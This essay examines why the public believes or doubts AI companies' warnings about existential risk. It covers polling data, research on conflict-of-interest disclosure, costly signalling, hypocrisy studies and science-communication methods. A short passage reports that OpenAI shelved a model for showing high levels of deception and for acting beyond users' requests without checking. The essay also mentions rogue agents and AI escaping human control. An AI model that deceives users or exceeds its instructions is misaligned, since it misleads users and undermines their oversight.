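*Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that 17% of respondents thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the 63% total to two thirds. Landymore reported that another 22% saw a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% who gave none of these answers.

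The poll also asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents thought the leaders believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. About a quarter chose neither answer.

This second question is about sincerity, so the 26% result doesn't mean that the other three quarters of Americans believe the warnings. Some people who consider the leaders sincere will still think they are wrong, which is how participants in the river pollution experiment saw the candidate with a history among environmentalists. Others may call the warnings marketing and still think the danger is real, because a company can advertise with a true statement.

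Since 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk and only about half thought AI leaders were sincere, at least 13% must have seen such a risk without saying the leaders were sincere. That is about one in five of the people who were worried. The real share could be much higher, because the calculation assumes that everyone who thought the leaders were sincere was also worried. Landymore's conclusion that the public believes what AI leaders say can't be true of these people, who must have other reasons to worry.

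### How distrust and fear can go together

The table matches each of the four kinds of trust and belief to the poll question that comes closest to it.

| Judgement | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the company | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 24% have a lot of trust or some trust in AI companies' leaders |
| Belief in the warning | *Politico*, September 2026 | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity |
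| Trust in the company to manage the danger | Anthropic, late 2025 | 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about AI |
| Trust in the product | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 21% trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time |

*Politico*'s question is a poor measure of belief in the warning, because it was about the danger and not about anyone's statement. The last row comes from a Quinnipiac University poll published under a headline about Americans using AI more while their views of it sour, so trust in the product can stay low even as more people use it.

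The results above come from different samples, but Quinnipiac asked the same people in September about both trust and danger. It found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders. Because these add up to 147%, at least 47% of respondents must have given both answers. If the answers were independent, about 54% would have given both (0.73 × 0.74). So a majority of Americans, or close to it, are both concerned and distrustful.

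There are at least four possible reasons for this combination, and they don't exclude one another.

**People already feared AI.** Distrust of AI companies doesn't matter if people's fear of AI didn't come from those companies. There is good evidence that the fear is older than the warnings of September 2026. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) appeared about two weeks before the heads of three AI companies signed the statement on extinction. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that in August 2025, 67% of respondents expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately not be able to control. Pew's figures, which Roser cites, go back to 2021, before ChatGPT, when people who were more concerned than excited about AI already outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one.

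It is less clear that people were afraid before any AI company had warned them, because executives and researchers had signed an open letter on the dangers in March 2023 and Elon Musk had been warning about AI for years. Some respondents may remember such a warning but have forgotten who gave it, as the Yale students had after four weeks.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a panel survey from June and July 2026. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet only 53% of the non-users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 91% of the heavy users. If warnings in the news were the main source of fear, we might expect the people who had heard most about AI to be the most negative. The comparison isn't conclusive,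 because people who dislike AI avoid using it, and heavy users may have heard mostly about its benefits.

**People hear the same warnings from sources they trust more than AI companies.** Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed the statement on extinction, and nearly three times as many people in Anthropic's survey trusted independent experts as trusted AI companies. In September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, an ally of President Trump, were both calling for federal action on AI, so Americans of most political views could hear concern from someone on their own side.

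This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these polls asked people where they had heard that AI was dangerous. The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is also a reason to be cautious about it, since participants trusted scientists far more than the news media but believed the same claim about AI equally whichever source it came from.

**People give companies credit for admitting danger.** On this view, distrustful people discount what a company says in its own favour and accept what it says against itself. A poll by the consulting firm Slingshot Strategies distinguishes between believing a warning and trusting the person who gives it. Between 23 March and 3 April, people answered open questions, as in a focus group, but in numbers closer to a national poll (*Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, 2026). One question quoted Musk calling AI a fundamental existential risk.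 His warnings "landed with many respondents", but a majority did not trust him to manage the risk (*Focus Poll*, 2026).

People seem more suspicious of good news. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked voters how much they trust government and technology industry leaders who say AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone. The firm concluded that voters are suspicious of leaders who tell them everything is OK.

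The two questions differ in too many ways to show that people suspect companies of hiding bad news, although that suspicion would explain why a warning convinced people and a reassurance didn't. Slingshot asked about Musk, who is famous and divisive, whereas Blue Rose combined politicians with executives. Musk's warning was about the survival of humanity, and the reassurance was about the economy. Respondents who agreed with Musk may also have already held that opinion. To find out whether his name made a difference, Slingshot would have had to show some respondents the same statement without it.

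**Distrust makes people more afraid.** A powerful technology is more frightening in the hands of people who seem careless or greedy. The Reuters/Ipsos question about companies not doing enough to prevent harm measures this mix of fear and distrust. In interviews YouGov conducted with an AI interviewer, 32% of participants brought up corporate responsibility, a theme that included profit motives and openness about risks. Who controls the technology matters a great deal to the 52% in Quinnipiac's September poll who were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

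Party differences also fit this explanation. Gallup (2026) found that Republicans were the most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, at 35%, down from 41% a year earlier. They are also the least alarmed. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats. However, Republicans may simply be following President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about existential risk.

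Fear of AI could also cause distrust of AI companies, since someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has good reason to distrust the people building it. A poll that measures both attitudes only once can't show which came first.

Quinnipiac could use its existing data to narrow down the possibilities by comparing concern among people who trust AI leaders with concern among those who don't. If more than about 54% of respondents were both concerned and distrustful, the two attitudes would tend to go together, as they should if either one causes the other. A figure close to 54% would suggest that people's fear had little to do with what they think of the companies. At present, the best-supported explanation is that people were already afraid. But that doesn't explain why 73% of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the companies were doing too little. Distrust probably contributes to that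 result.

### Opinion before and after September 2026

If the warnings of September 2026 changed many minds, polls that repeat the same question should show a jump. The table lists the share of negative answers to five questions that pollsters asked at least twice.

| Poll | Negative answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentley University and Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | nearly 40% (May 2026) |
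| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% (April 2025) | 64% (March 2026) |
| Annenberg | AI will have a negative impact on the US over ten years | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

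The two largest increases came before September. Semafor reported the first as a reversal after two years of improving attitudes. The second comes from a list of trends by Quinnipiac University (2026), which also shows that the share of Americans who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. In May, most people already thought AI was developing too fast, according to YouGov (2026).

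Only the last two rows compare opinion before and after the September warnings, and neither shows a clear change. The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose 3 points to 39%, the highest since the question was first asked in March, but the rise could easily be chance. The two results each have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the difference between them has a margin of about 4.2 points (3 × √2).

The warnings may still have had an effect. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. If the news had turned 5% of these people against AI, the national figure would have risen by about 3.5 points (0.69 × 5), which is usually too small a change for a poll of this size to detect. The warnings could also have pushed people in opposite directions, convincing some and making others suspect a sales pitch. These questions are about AI's overall effect,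 so someone could become more worried about extinction without changing an answer about daily life.

A clear rise would also be hard to attribute to the companies. The news also covered OpenAI's rogue agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Politicians took up the subject, and neighbours of data centres were complaining about noise just before an election. Each could have worried people even if Amodei and Altman had said nothing. Opinion had also been worsening for a year and might have kept worsening anyway.

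People who follow news about AI probably differed from others beforehand, so comparing the two groups would not solve the problem. Questioning the same people before and after a warning would help. Annenberg's survey questioned the same people twice, although both rounds took place before September. Of the 1,330 people in the first round, 1,241 took part again about four months later. Average expectations hardly changed, but the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else. Many people had either changed their minds or never had a firm opinion. A panel like this could show who changed after a warning, but researchers would still need an experiment to find out whether it mattered that the warning came from a company.

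### How the wording changes the answers

The difference between June and September polls about extinction is a poor measure of the effect of the September warnings, because the polls offered different answers and only the June poll left out people who are not registered to vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought in early June that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In *Politico*'s September poll, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, and 63% called it at least moderate. The apparent rise in belief is 10 points if "likely" is matched with the first of these groups and 36 points if it is matched with the second.

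"Moderate" is an especially vague word for this kind of risk. A 10% chance would be low for rain but alarmingly high for the end of humanity, so respondents who agreed with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% could reasonably have called the risk moderate or significant. Some of the 26% who chose "moderate" may just have wanted a middle answer.

The answers a poll offers also affect results on policy questions. When *Politico* asked people whether to pause development because AI is already good enough or continue because of the benefits, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans also wanted to slow development but not stop it. So some of the people who chose a pause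 in *Politico*'s poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if the poll had offered one.

Roser shows how much a middle option can affect poll results. When Pew asked people in June 2026 whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, 37% chose the middle option and only 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac's question about harm and good has no middle option, and 34% gave the positive answer. Still, every survey he compared found more negative than positive views, so the general direction of opinion doesn't depend on how pollsters ask.

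Mentioning AI may increase the concern people report. In Blue Rose's poll, 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose their job in the next year, but 56% were concerned about a job loss in that time because of AI. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because it covers only some of the ways to lose a job. The gap is small and could be chance. If it isn't, the words "artificial intelligence" led some people to express a worry they wouldn't otherwise have mentioned, and this could affect every poll about AI risk.

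### Fear of extinction as a low priority

Even people who say they expect AI to end humanity rarely treat it as urgent. In the June poll that Jain described, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought that AI could end humanity but didn't name it. By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both held that belief and named AI, or roughly one in 14 of those who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, about one in 18 named AI, so expecting extinction made very little difference to whether voters gave it priority.

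Jain's title says these voters don't care, but there are other explanations. Voters could name only two issues, and the cost of living affects them today. They may also think voting can't do anything about AI, or have in mind a danger a century away. Still, if these voters really thought AI was likely to kill their children, we would expect them to mention it more often. Many of the 27% had probably given the idea little thought until the pollster mentioned it, and then found it plausible. A warning from an AI company can therefore win agreement in a survey and still have almost no influence on what people do.

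People give AI a higher priority when asked about the future. In a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. People also react strongly to dangers that could affect their own lives. When Slingshot told people about a forecast that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, they connected it directly with their own work and households, and 48% responded with fear or firm opposition to AI replacing jobs. In Annenberg's panel, expectations of AI's effect on the country barely changed between the early spring and summer of 2026, but opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%.

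## Disclosure, outside checks and costly action as ways to earn belief

A company that wants more than agreement in a survey has to address the suspicion that it profits from its warnings. It can disclose its financial interest, let outsiders check its claims, or do something expensive that would make little sense if it didn't believe them.

### Admitting a conflict of interest

Disclosure means telling the audience about a speaker's conflict of interest, in the hope that they will discount the claim by the right amount. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. It is easy to do, but it leaves the conflict in place.

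Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Students guessed how much money each jar held and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance, so they needed advice from other students who had examined them closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high. The table gives rounded averages.

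| What earned the adviser money | Advice | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | $16 | $14 |
| A high guess, without disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| A high guess, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

Disclosure made the guessers more sceptical, and they guessed about $6 below the advice instead of $3 below it. But the advisers raised their advice by $4 when they knew the guessers had learned about the conflict, so the guesses went up when they should have come down. The guessers earned less than they would have without the disclosure.

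Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may feel morally free to exaggerate once the audience knows about the conflict of interest, and that they may also exaggerate to make up for how much they expect the audience to discount their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). They also found that people corrected better for biased advice when they saw it next to unbiased advice. A news report could offer this comparison by printing an AI company's estimate of a danger alongside one from an independent scientist.

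Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain studied advisers who would earn a bonus if people chose the worse of two lotteries. People who learned about the bonus trusted the advice less but were more likely to follow it, partly because refusing would have looked like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the adviser disclosed the bonus, or when people could choose in private. Someone reading Dario Amodei's essays at home feels little of it, so the pressure is a bigger problem for doctors and financial advisers than for AI companies.

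A later paper by Sah, Prashant Malaviya and Debora Thompson, *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as an Expertise Cue* (2018), is more worrying for AI. It found that a disclosure could make readers who weren't thinking carefully trust a blogger more, because it made the blogger seem like an expert. Readers who thought about the disclosure trusted the blogger less. When an AI executive mentions his company's financial interest, casual readers might likewise trust him more because it mainly reminds them that he is an insider.

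In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found a clearer benefit of disclosure. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict of interest often chose to avoid having one. An AI company can't avoid its conflict, because selling AI is its business.

Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many of those experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. AI warnings are even harder to correct for than the coin advice. The guessers knew that the advice was probably too high, but someone who learns that a warning may attract investors and drive away customers doesn't know which way to adjust.

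### Outside standards and procedures

Most Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards, but following outside rules may not make people trust a company more. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) tested whether such rules raise trust.

The researchers recruited 600 people in Singapore through Telegram groups in February 2024. Each person graded 40 short descriptions of invented AI companies, and the first 13 were practice and left out of the analysis. Each description had five parts, covering the company's attitude to society, its standards, its data, the reliability of its technology and its openness. Each part had three versions, which makes 243 possible companies. A company with the worst version of every part scored about 2.9 points. The table shows how much some of the better versions added.

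| What the company does | Compared with | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Explains fully how its AI works | Explaining nothing | 1.82 |
| Explains selectively how its AI works | Explaining nothing | 0.87 |
| Envisions its technology's benefits for society and uses customers' feedback | Doing neither | 1.52 |
| Envisions the benefits but ignores feedback | Doing neither | 0.69 |
| Follows international industry standards | Following its own standards | 0.62 |
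| Follows national industry standards | Following its own standards | 0.47 |
| Builds AI that copes with many complex environments | AI that copes only with standard ones | 0.14 |

External standards made a company seem more trustworthy than an internal code did, and it mattered little whether the standards were national or international. Openness and attention to feedback had more than twice as large an effect. The technology's performance had little effect, perhaps because participants assumed it would work well enough for them.

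These results don't show that outside checks matter less than openness. The descriptions mentioned no inspector, so the 0.62 points measure the effect of following somebody else's rules, not of having them enforced. The descriptions also stated as fact that a company "provides full explanations", whereas in real life people would have to take the company's word for it or rely on an outsider to confirm it. People who rate 40 similar descriptions in a row also notice differences that they might overlook in the news. And the experiment measured trust in companies, not belief in what they say about danger.

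Real companies disclose much less than the best of these invented ones. Just Capital's *The Public Wants to Believe in Corporate AI* reports a March 2026 survey of 2,012 Americans. Their three highest priorities for AI all concerned safety, including preventing harm, deception and manipulation. The organisation, which ranks companies on responsible business practices, also reviewed what 110 companies publish about AI. Only 37% disclosed any principles for responsible AI, and 16 companies mentioned preventing harm, deception and manipulation. Just Capital expects people to trust companies more if the companies show how they manage the risks, but it didn't test this.

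Experiments on industry-funded research suggest that safeguards often fail to repair trust. Besley and colleagues found that none of the partners added to a project made up for Kellogg's involvement. They then tested procedures meant to limit bias and reported the result in *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence on the Perceived Procedural Fairness of Risk-Related Research* (2019).

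For *Open Science and Public Trust in Science* (2022), Tom Rosman and colleagues surveyed 504 people in Germany and ran an experiment with 588 more to find out whether scientists gain trust by making their data, materials and code public. They found that scientists generally do, though the experiment gave less consistent results. But openness did not cancel out the harm that private funding does to trust.

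The best evidence that a procedure can preserve trust comes from the survey by Barrios and colleagues, where the loss of trust disappeared once the credit card company had given up its right to review the paper. This safeguard may have worked because people could easily understand that the company could no longer interfere. If the same is true of the outside evaluators Amodei has promised to admit, the public will care whether they can publish their findings without Anthropic's permission.

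### A warning that governments confirmed

In December 2026, two AI companies gave a warning that outsiders had already confirmed. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. It urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to switch quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. The same day, eight companies supported the guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which did not mention any discovery.

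Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the British had learned of it from their American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not say which algorithms were at risk, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the Americans.

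Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves two days later. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They withheld their methods and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. They also moved up the switch of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

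The order of events helps the companies' credibility. Two governments treated the discovery as real before either company took credit for it, which anyone who suspected a publicity stunt would have to explain. The governments also supported the reassuring part of the message, since Whitehouse said that people should not worry about their bank accounts. But the announcement still advertises what the companies' unreleased models can do, so outside confirmation of a danger doesn't remove the commercial benefit of warning about it.

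How much a confirmation should add depends on whether the outsider checked the claim. Take the listener from an earlier example, who was 72% sure of a danger after a company's warning because she suspected it of seeking publicity. Suppose an agency would confirm 90% of true warnings and 5% of false ones. Its confirmation should raise her belief to

0.72 × 0.9 ÷ (0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.05) ≈ 98%

If the agency just repeated what the company told it, it would confirm true and false warnings equally often, and her belief should stay at 72%. For the public, the British confirmation falls somewhere in between, because Whitehouse didn't explain how his agency had verified the discovery.

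An attack that Anthropic published in July, on a proposed digital signature method called HAWK, was easier to check. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, researchers can share the code for such an attack so that anyone can confirm it recovers secret keys. The December discovery was probably too dangerous to publish that way because it concerned systems in use. The public may therefore have to rely more on institutions that can't show their evidence when the danger is more serious.

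The December statement is too recent for anyone to have published a measurement of its effect on belief. A poll taken afterwards couldn't isolate that effect anyway, because the government announcements came first. A researcher could instead show all participants the companies' statement and tell a random half of them about the British confirmation.

### Why costly acts are better evidence than words

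A warning is easy to publish, so a company that fears its own technology and one that only wants to look responsible can both issue one. A costly act is better evidence if the company that is only pretending would be unwilling to take it. Michael Spence made this argument about education and employers in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where he pointed out that the cost must be lower for people who have the quality employers want. If an act has the same cost and benefit for everyone, it reveals nothing about who is sincere, however expensive it is.

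Suppose a company could earn $100 million by releasing a model that has a 10% chance of causing serious harm. If the harm happened, lawsuits and bad press would cost the company $500 million. A company that cares only about money would release the model, because its expected loss would be only $50 million. A company that also minds the harm itself, as much as it would mind losing another $1 billion, would count the expected loss as $150 million and hold the model back. Outsiders could then tell the two companies apart by what they did. But if lawsuits and bad press would cost $2 billion, even the company that cares only about money would expect to lose $200 million. Both companies would hold the model back, so outsiders would learn nothing about their motives.

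There is some evidence that people respond to such acts. In *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (2018), Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues studied a campaign for home solar panels in 58 American towns. Volunteers who had themselves installed panels through the programme recruited 63% more households than those who hadn't. The volunteers who installed panels may have been keener and therefore better at recruiting, but the team's randomised survey experiments also supported the idea that people are persuaded by those who act on their own advice.

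Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic may have worked in a similar way. Public attention to AI risk surged in the days after he announced it, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. They add that calls for a slowdown by the heads of AI companies increased attention further, so we can't tell how much of it was due to his giving up his job.

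### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model would also go beyond what people had asked without checking with them.

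This decision is better evidence that OpenAI takes the danger seriously than any of its statements, because the company gave up sales. OpenAI also confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so it doesn't look like planned publicity.

However, a company that cared only about money might have done the same. An agent that deceives users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and customers could sue over the damage. A few weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe. A scandal just before a share sale would have been especially expensive. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost some weeks of sales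 rather than a whole generation of products.

Even a clear sacrifice would only show that OpenAI believed the model was dangerous. People who think AI researchers sincerely overestimate the technology would have no reason to change their minds.

### The dispute over Anthropic's words and conduct

Critics accuse Anthropic of failing to act on its warnings. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and conclude that it is "not a safe AI company".

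The statement doesn't specify which pledges, but the centre says in its accompanying announcement that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports the centre's charges that Anthropic pitches self-improving AI to investors as an advantage and has lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

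The signatories include both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they can't all be promoting the same policy. A few have commercial interests. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company and co-founded Musk's xAI. But many others are philosophers, mathematicians and lawyers with no obvious stake in Anthropic's failure.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained the February decision to *Time* magazine when it was made, saying it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors carried on. The company doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply to the November statement.

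Kaplan's reason is compatible with sincere fear, because a company could want everyone to pause yet think that pausing alone would sacrifice its business without reducing the danger. If sincere and insincere companies would both refuse to pause alone, the refusal is weak evidence against Anthropic's sincerity. But the original pledge impressed people because it seemed to commit Anthropic to a sacrifice, and Anthropic could have foreseen that competition would give it a reason to back out. People now have reason to trust the company's next promise less.

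The lobbying charge, if true, would be more damaging. A binding law would also restrain competitors, so a company that feared the technology but couldn't pause alone should welcome one. Weakening such a law would be hard to reconcile with Kaplan's explanation, unless the company had good reason to think the bill was badly designed.

Anthropic can argue that its warnings have already hurt it. It told investors in its share sale documents that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*. This is weak evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. The accusations don't seem to have put off investors, since the share sale raised more than $81 billion, according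 to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

### Experiments on hypocrisy

Nobody seems to have measured whether the dispute changed the public's view of Anthropic or of its warnings, but there are experiments on other companies and speakers. In *Corporate Hypocrisy* (2009), Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz showed people a company's statement about its social responsibility and a report of conduct that contradicted it. People thought the company was more hypocritical if they read the statement first. Anthropic made its pledges first and dropped them later, which is the less favourable order. In the experiments, preparing people for criticism reduced the damage.

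*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), by Jillian Jordan and colleagues, found that people resent hypocrites mainly for giving a false impression of their own virtue. Participants judged someone who condemned a behaviour but admitted to doing it no more harshly than someone who did it without condemning it. The study looked at individuals, but it suggests that people may forgive Anthropic for building the technology it fears, because the company has always been open about doing so. The word "quietly" is therefore an important part of the accusation about its pledges, and Kaplan's interview is a reason to dispute that word.

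Research on climate scientists comes closest to the situation of a company that warns about its own work. For *Statements About Climate Researchers' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Credibility and the Impact of Their Advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber told people about a researcher who gave advice on saving energy, and varied how much energy the researcher used at home and for travel. They reported that a large carbon footprint made the researcher less credible and people less willing to save energy themselves. These are judgements about the adviser and the advice, so a reader could think the researcher a hypocrite and still believe that the climate is warming, just as Dave Karpf accepts much of Amodei's warning but refuses to trust him with the solution.

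A second study by the same three researchers, *Climate Change Communicators' Carbon Footprints Affect Their Audience's Policy Support* (2019), found that people also gave less support to policies when the person advocating them had a large carbon footprint. The loss of credibility was much smaller if that person had since reduced their footprint. If people judge companies the same way, Anthropic could regain some credibility by holding back a model while a competitor sells a similar one.

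## Explanation and dialogue in science communication

A company that can't get rid of its conflict of interest can still choose how it talks to people. It can publish explanations of its technology and the dangers, or it can meet an audience and answer questions. Researchers in science communication have argued for about 40 years over whether explanation works, mostly about topics such as genetically modified (GM) food and nuclear power. Many now prefer dialogue, but few experiments have compared the two fairly.

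### The deficit model

The deficit model is the view that public distrust comes from a lack of knowledge and that explanation will cure it. On this view, people oppose nuclear power or genetic engineering because they don't understand the science. Surveys from the 1980s onwards made this plausible by showing how few people could answer basic questions, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms.

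If the model is right, people who know more about science should like it more. Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, using 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included quiz questions, such as whether the centre of the Earth is very hot, and questions about attitudes to science. Allum and colleagues compared knowledge with attitudes among people of the same age, sex and education.

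On average, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz had attitudes 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. The figure was 0.14 for general knowledge and general attitudes to science. General knowledge was unrelated to attitudes to GM food and slightly negatively related to attitudes to environmental science.

Even with a correlation of 0.14 between knowledge and attitudes, explanation would change attitudes only slightly. If a campaign raised everyone's knowledge by one standard deviation, an average person would then know more than 84% of the population did before. If knowledge caused the difference in attitudes, that person's attitude would be more favourable than those of only 56% of the population before the campaign. The true effect is probably smaller, because people who already like science read more about it.

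Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, using a survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. Their estimate of the relationship between knowledge and attitudes was 0.158, and the relationship was positive everywhere except Morocco. Their measure of knowledge was crude, since one question asked whether people had ever heard of a vaccine and another asked how well they understood a definition the interviewer had just read out. As Sturgis and colleagues point out, supporters of the deficit model can cite how consistent the relationship is, while critics can cite how little of people's attitudes it explains. The relationship can also reverse on disputed subjects. In one study they reviewed, people who knew more about the science of biofuels thought biofuels were riskier.

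Information may still be useful even if quiz scores correlate only weakly with attitudes. Someone who worries about eating a modified tomato might feel better on learning that ordinary tomatoes contain genes too, but has no reason to feel better on learning that the centre of the Earth is hot. Consistent with this, Allum and colleagues estimated that knowledge of biology went with more favourable attitudes to GM food, by about 0.07, while general knowledge didn't. To find out whether information changes minds, researchers have to give people facts that bear on their worries and see how they respond.

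### Informing, consulting and taking part

Dialogue is a two-way exchange in which audience members can question the speaker and get answers. Organisations use the word more loosely, for anything from a website to a citizens' jury. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (Rowe and Frewer, 2005) lists more than 100 methods of engaging the public and sorts them by the direction in which information flows.

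| Type | Who informs whom | What an AI company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Public communication | The organisation informs the public | Publish an essay on the dangers of AI |
| Public consultation | The public informs the organisation | Survey people on which uses of AI worry them |
| Public participation | Each informs the other | Let a panel of citizens question its engineers and advise it on safety rules |

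In a consultation, the organisation collects the opinions people already have. Participation is supposed to change opinions, including the organisation's. Rowe and Frewer want researchers to judge the three types by different standards. An essay works if the right people receive the information and take it in, while a survey works if it collects the full range of relevant views. Either can succeed without increasing trust in the organisation.

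A chatbot that answers questions about a company's safety policy is hard to place in this table. It is dialogue in the everyday sense, because the user asks questions and gets answers. But if nobody at the company reads the questions or might change the policy because of them, the chatbot is closer to a written explanation that is easy to search.

### Why dialogue might build trust

The most obvious advantage of dialogue is that it can address the listener's own objections. An essay writer has to guess what readers doubt, and will bore some of them by answering questions they don't have.

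Dialogue can also show respect. Kalla and Broockman (2019) argue in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* that people resist persuasion partly to protect their self-image. Changing their minds would mean admitting a mistake, and they dislike feeling manipulated. People have less to defend when a speaker asks for their views and doesn't condemn them. Respect may also increase their trust in the speaker's goodwill, which is often the part of trust that is missing. Brand and Stafford (2022) mention in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines* a study of communities living with pollution. Residents who distrusted what scientists told them mostly doubted that the scientists had their interests at heart, and had fewer doubts about their expertise.

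Some kinds of dialogue give people a say in a decision. People may accept a rule they dislike if they had a fair chance to influence it.

These ideas lead to different predictions.

| How dialogue helps | What experiments should find |
|---|---|
| It answers objections | A text that answers the same objections works about as well, if people read it |
| It shows respect | The same arguments work less well without the respectful listening, and ratings of the speaker's goodwill rise |
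| It gives people a say | Trust rises only if the audience can change something, and may fall if people discover that they couldn't |

Dialogue may also work simply because a conversation usually takes longer than reading a leaflet and conveys more information. If so, a longer leaflet would work too. To rule this out, researchers have to give both groups the same content and change only the format.

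### Chatbots that answer objections

Altay, Schwartz and colleagues (2022) came close to doing this with GM food in *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*. One group used a chatbot to choose among common arguments against GM food and read the replies. Another group saw all the arguments and replies at once, as ordinary text. Others read either a neutral description of GM organisms or a statement that scientists agree they are safe.

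The statement about scientific agreement made attitudes somewhat more positive, and the replies to objections made them much more positive. People who were initially most opposed changed most. These results count against the view that facts never change minds. Altay and colleagues found no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive than the list, which fits the prediction that a text answering the same objections works about as well.

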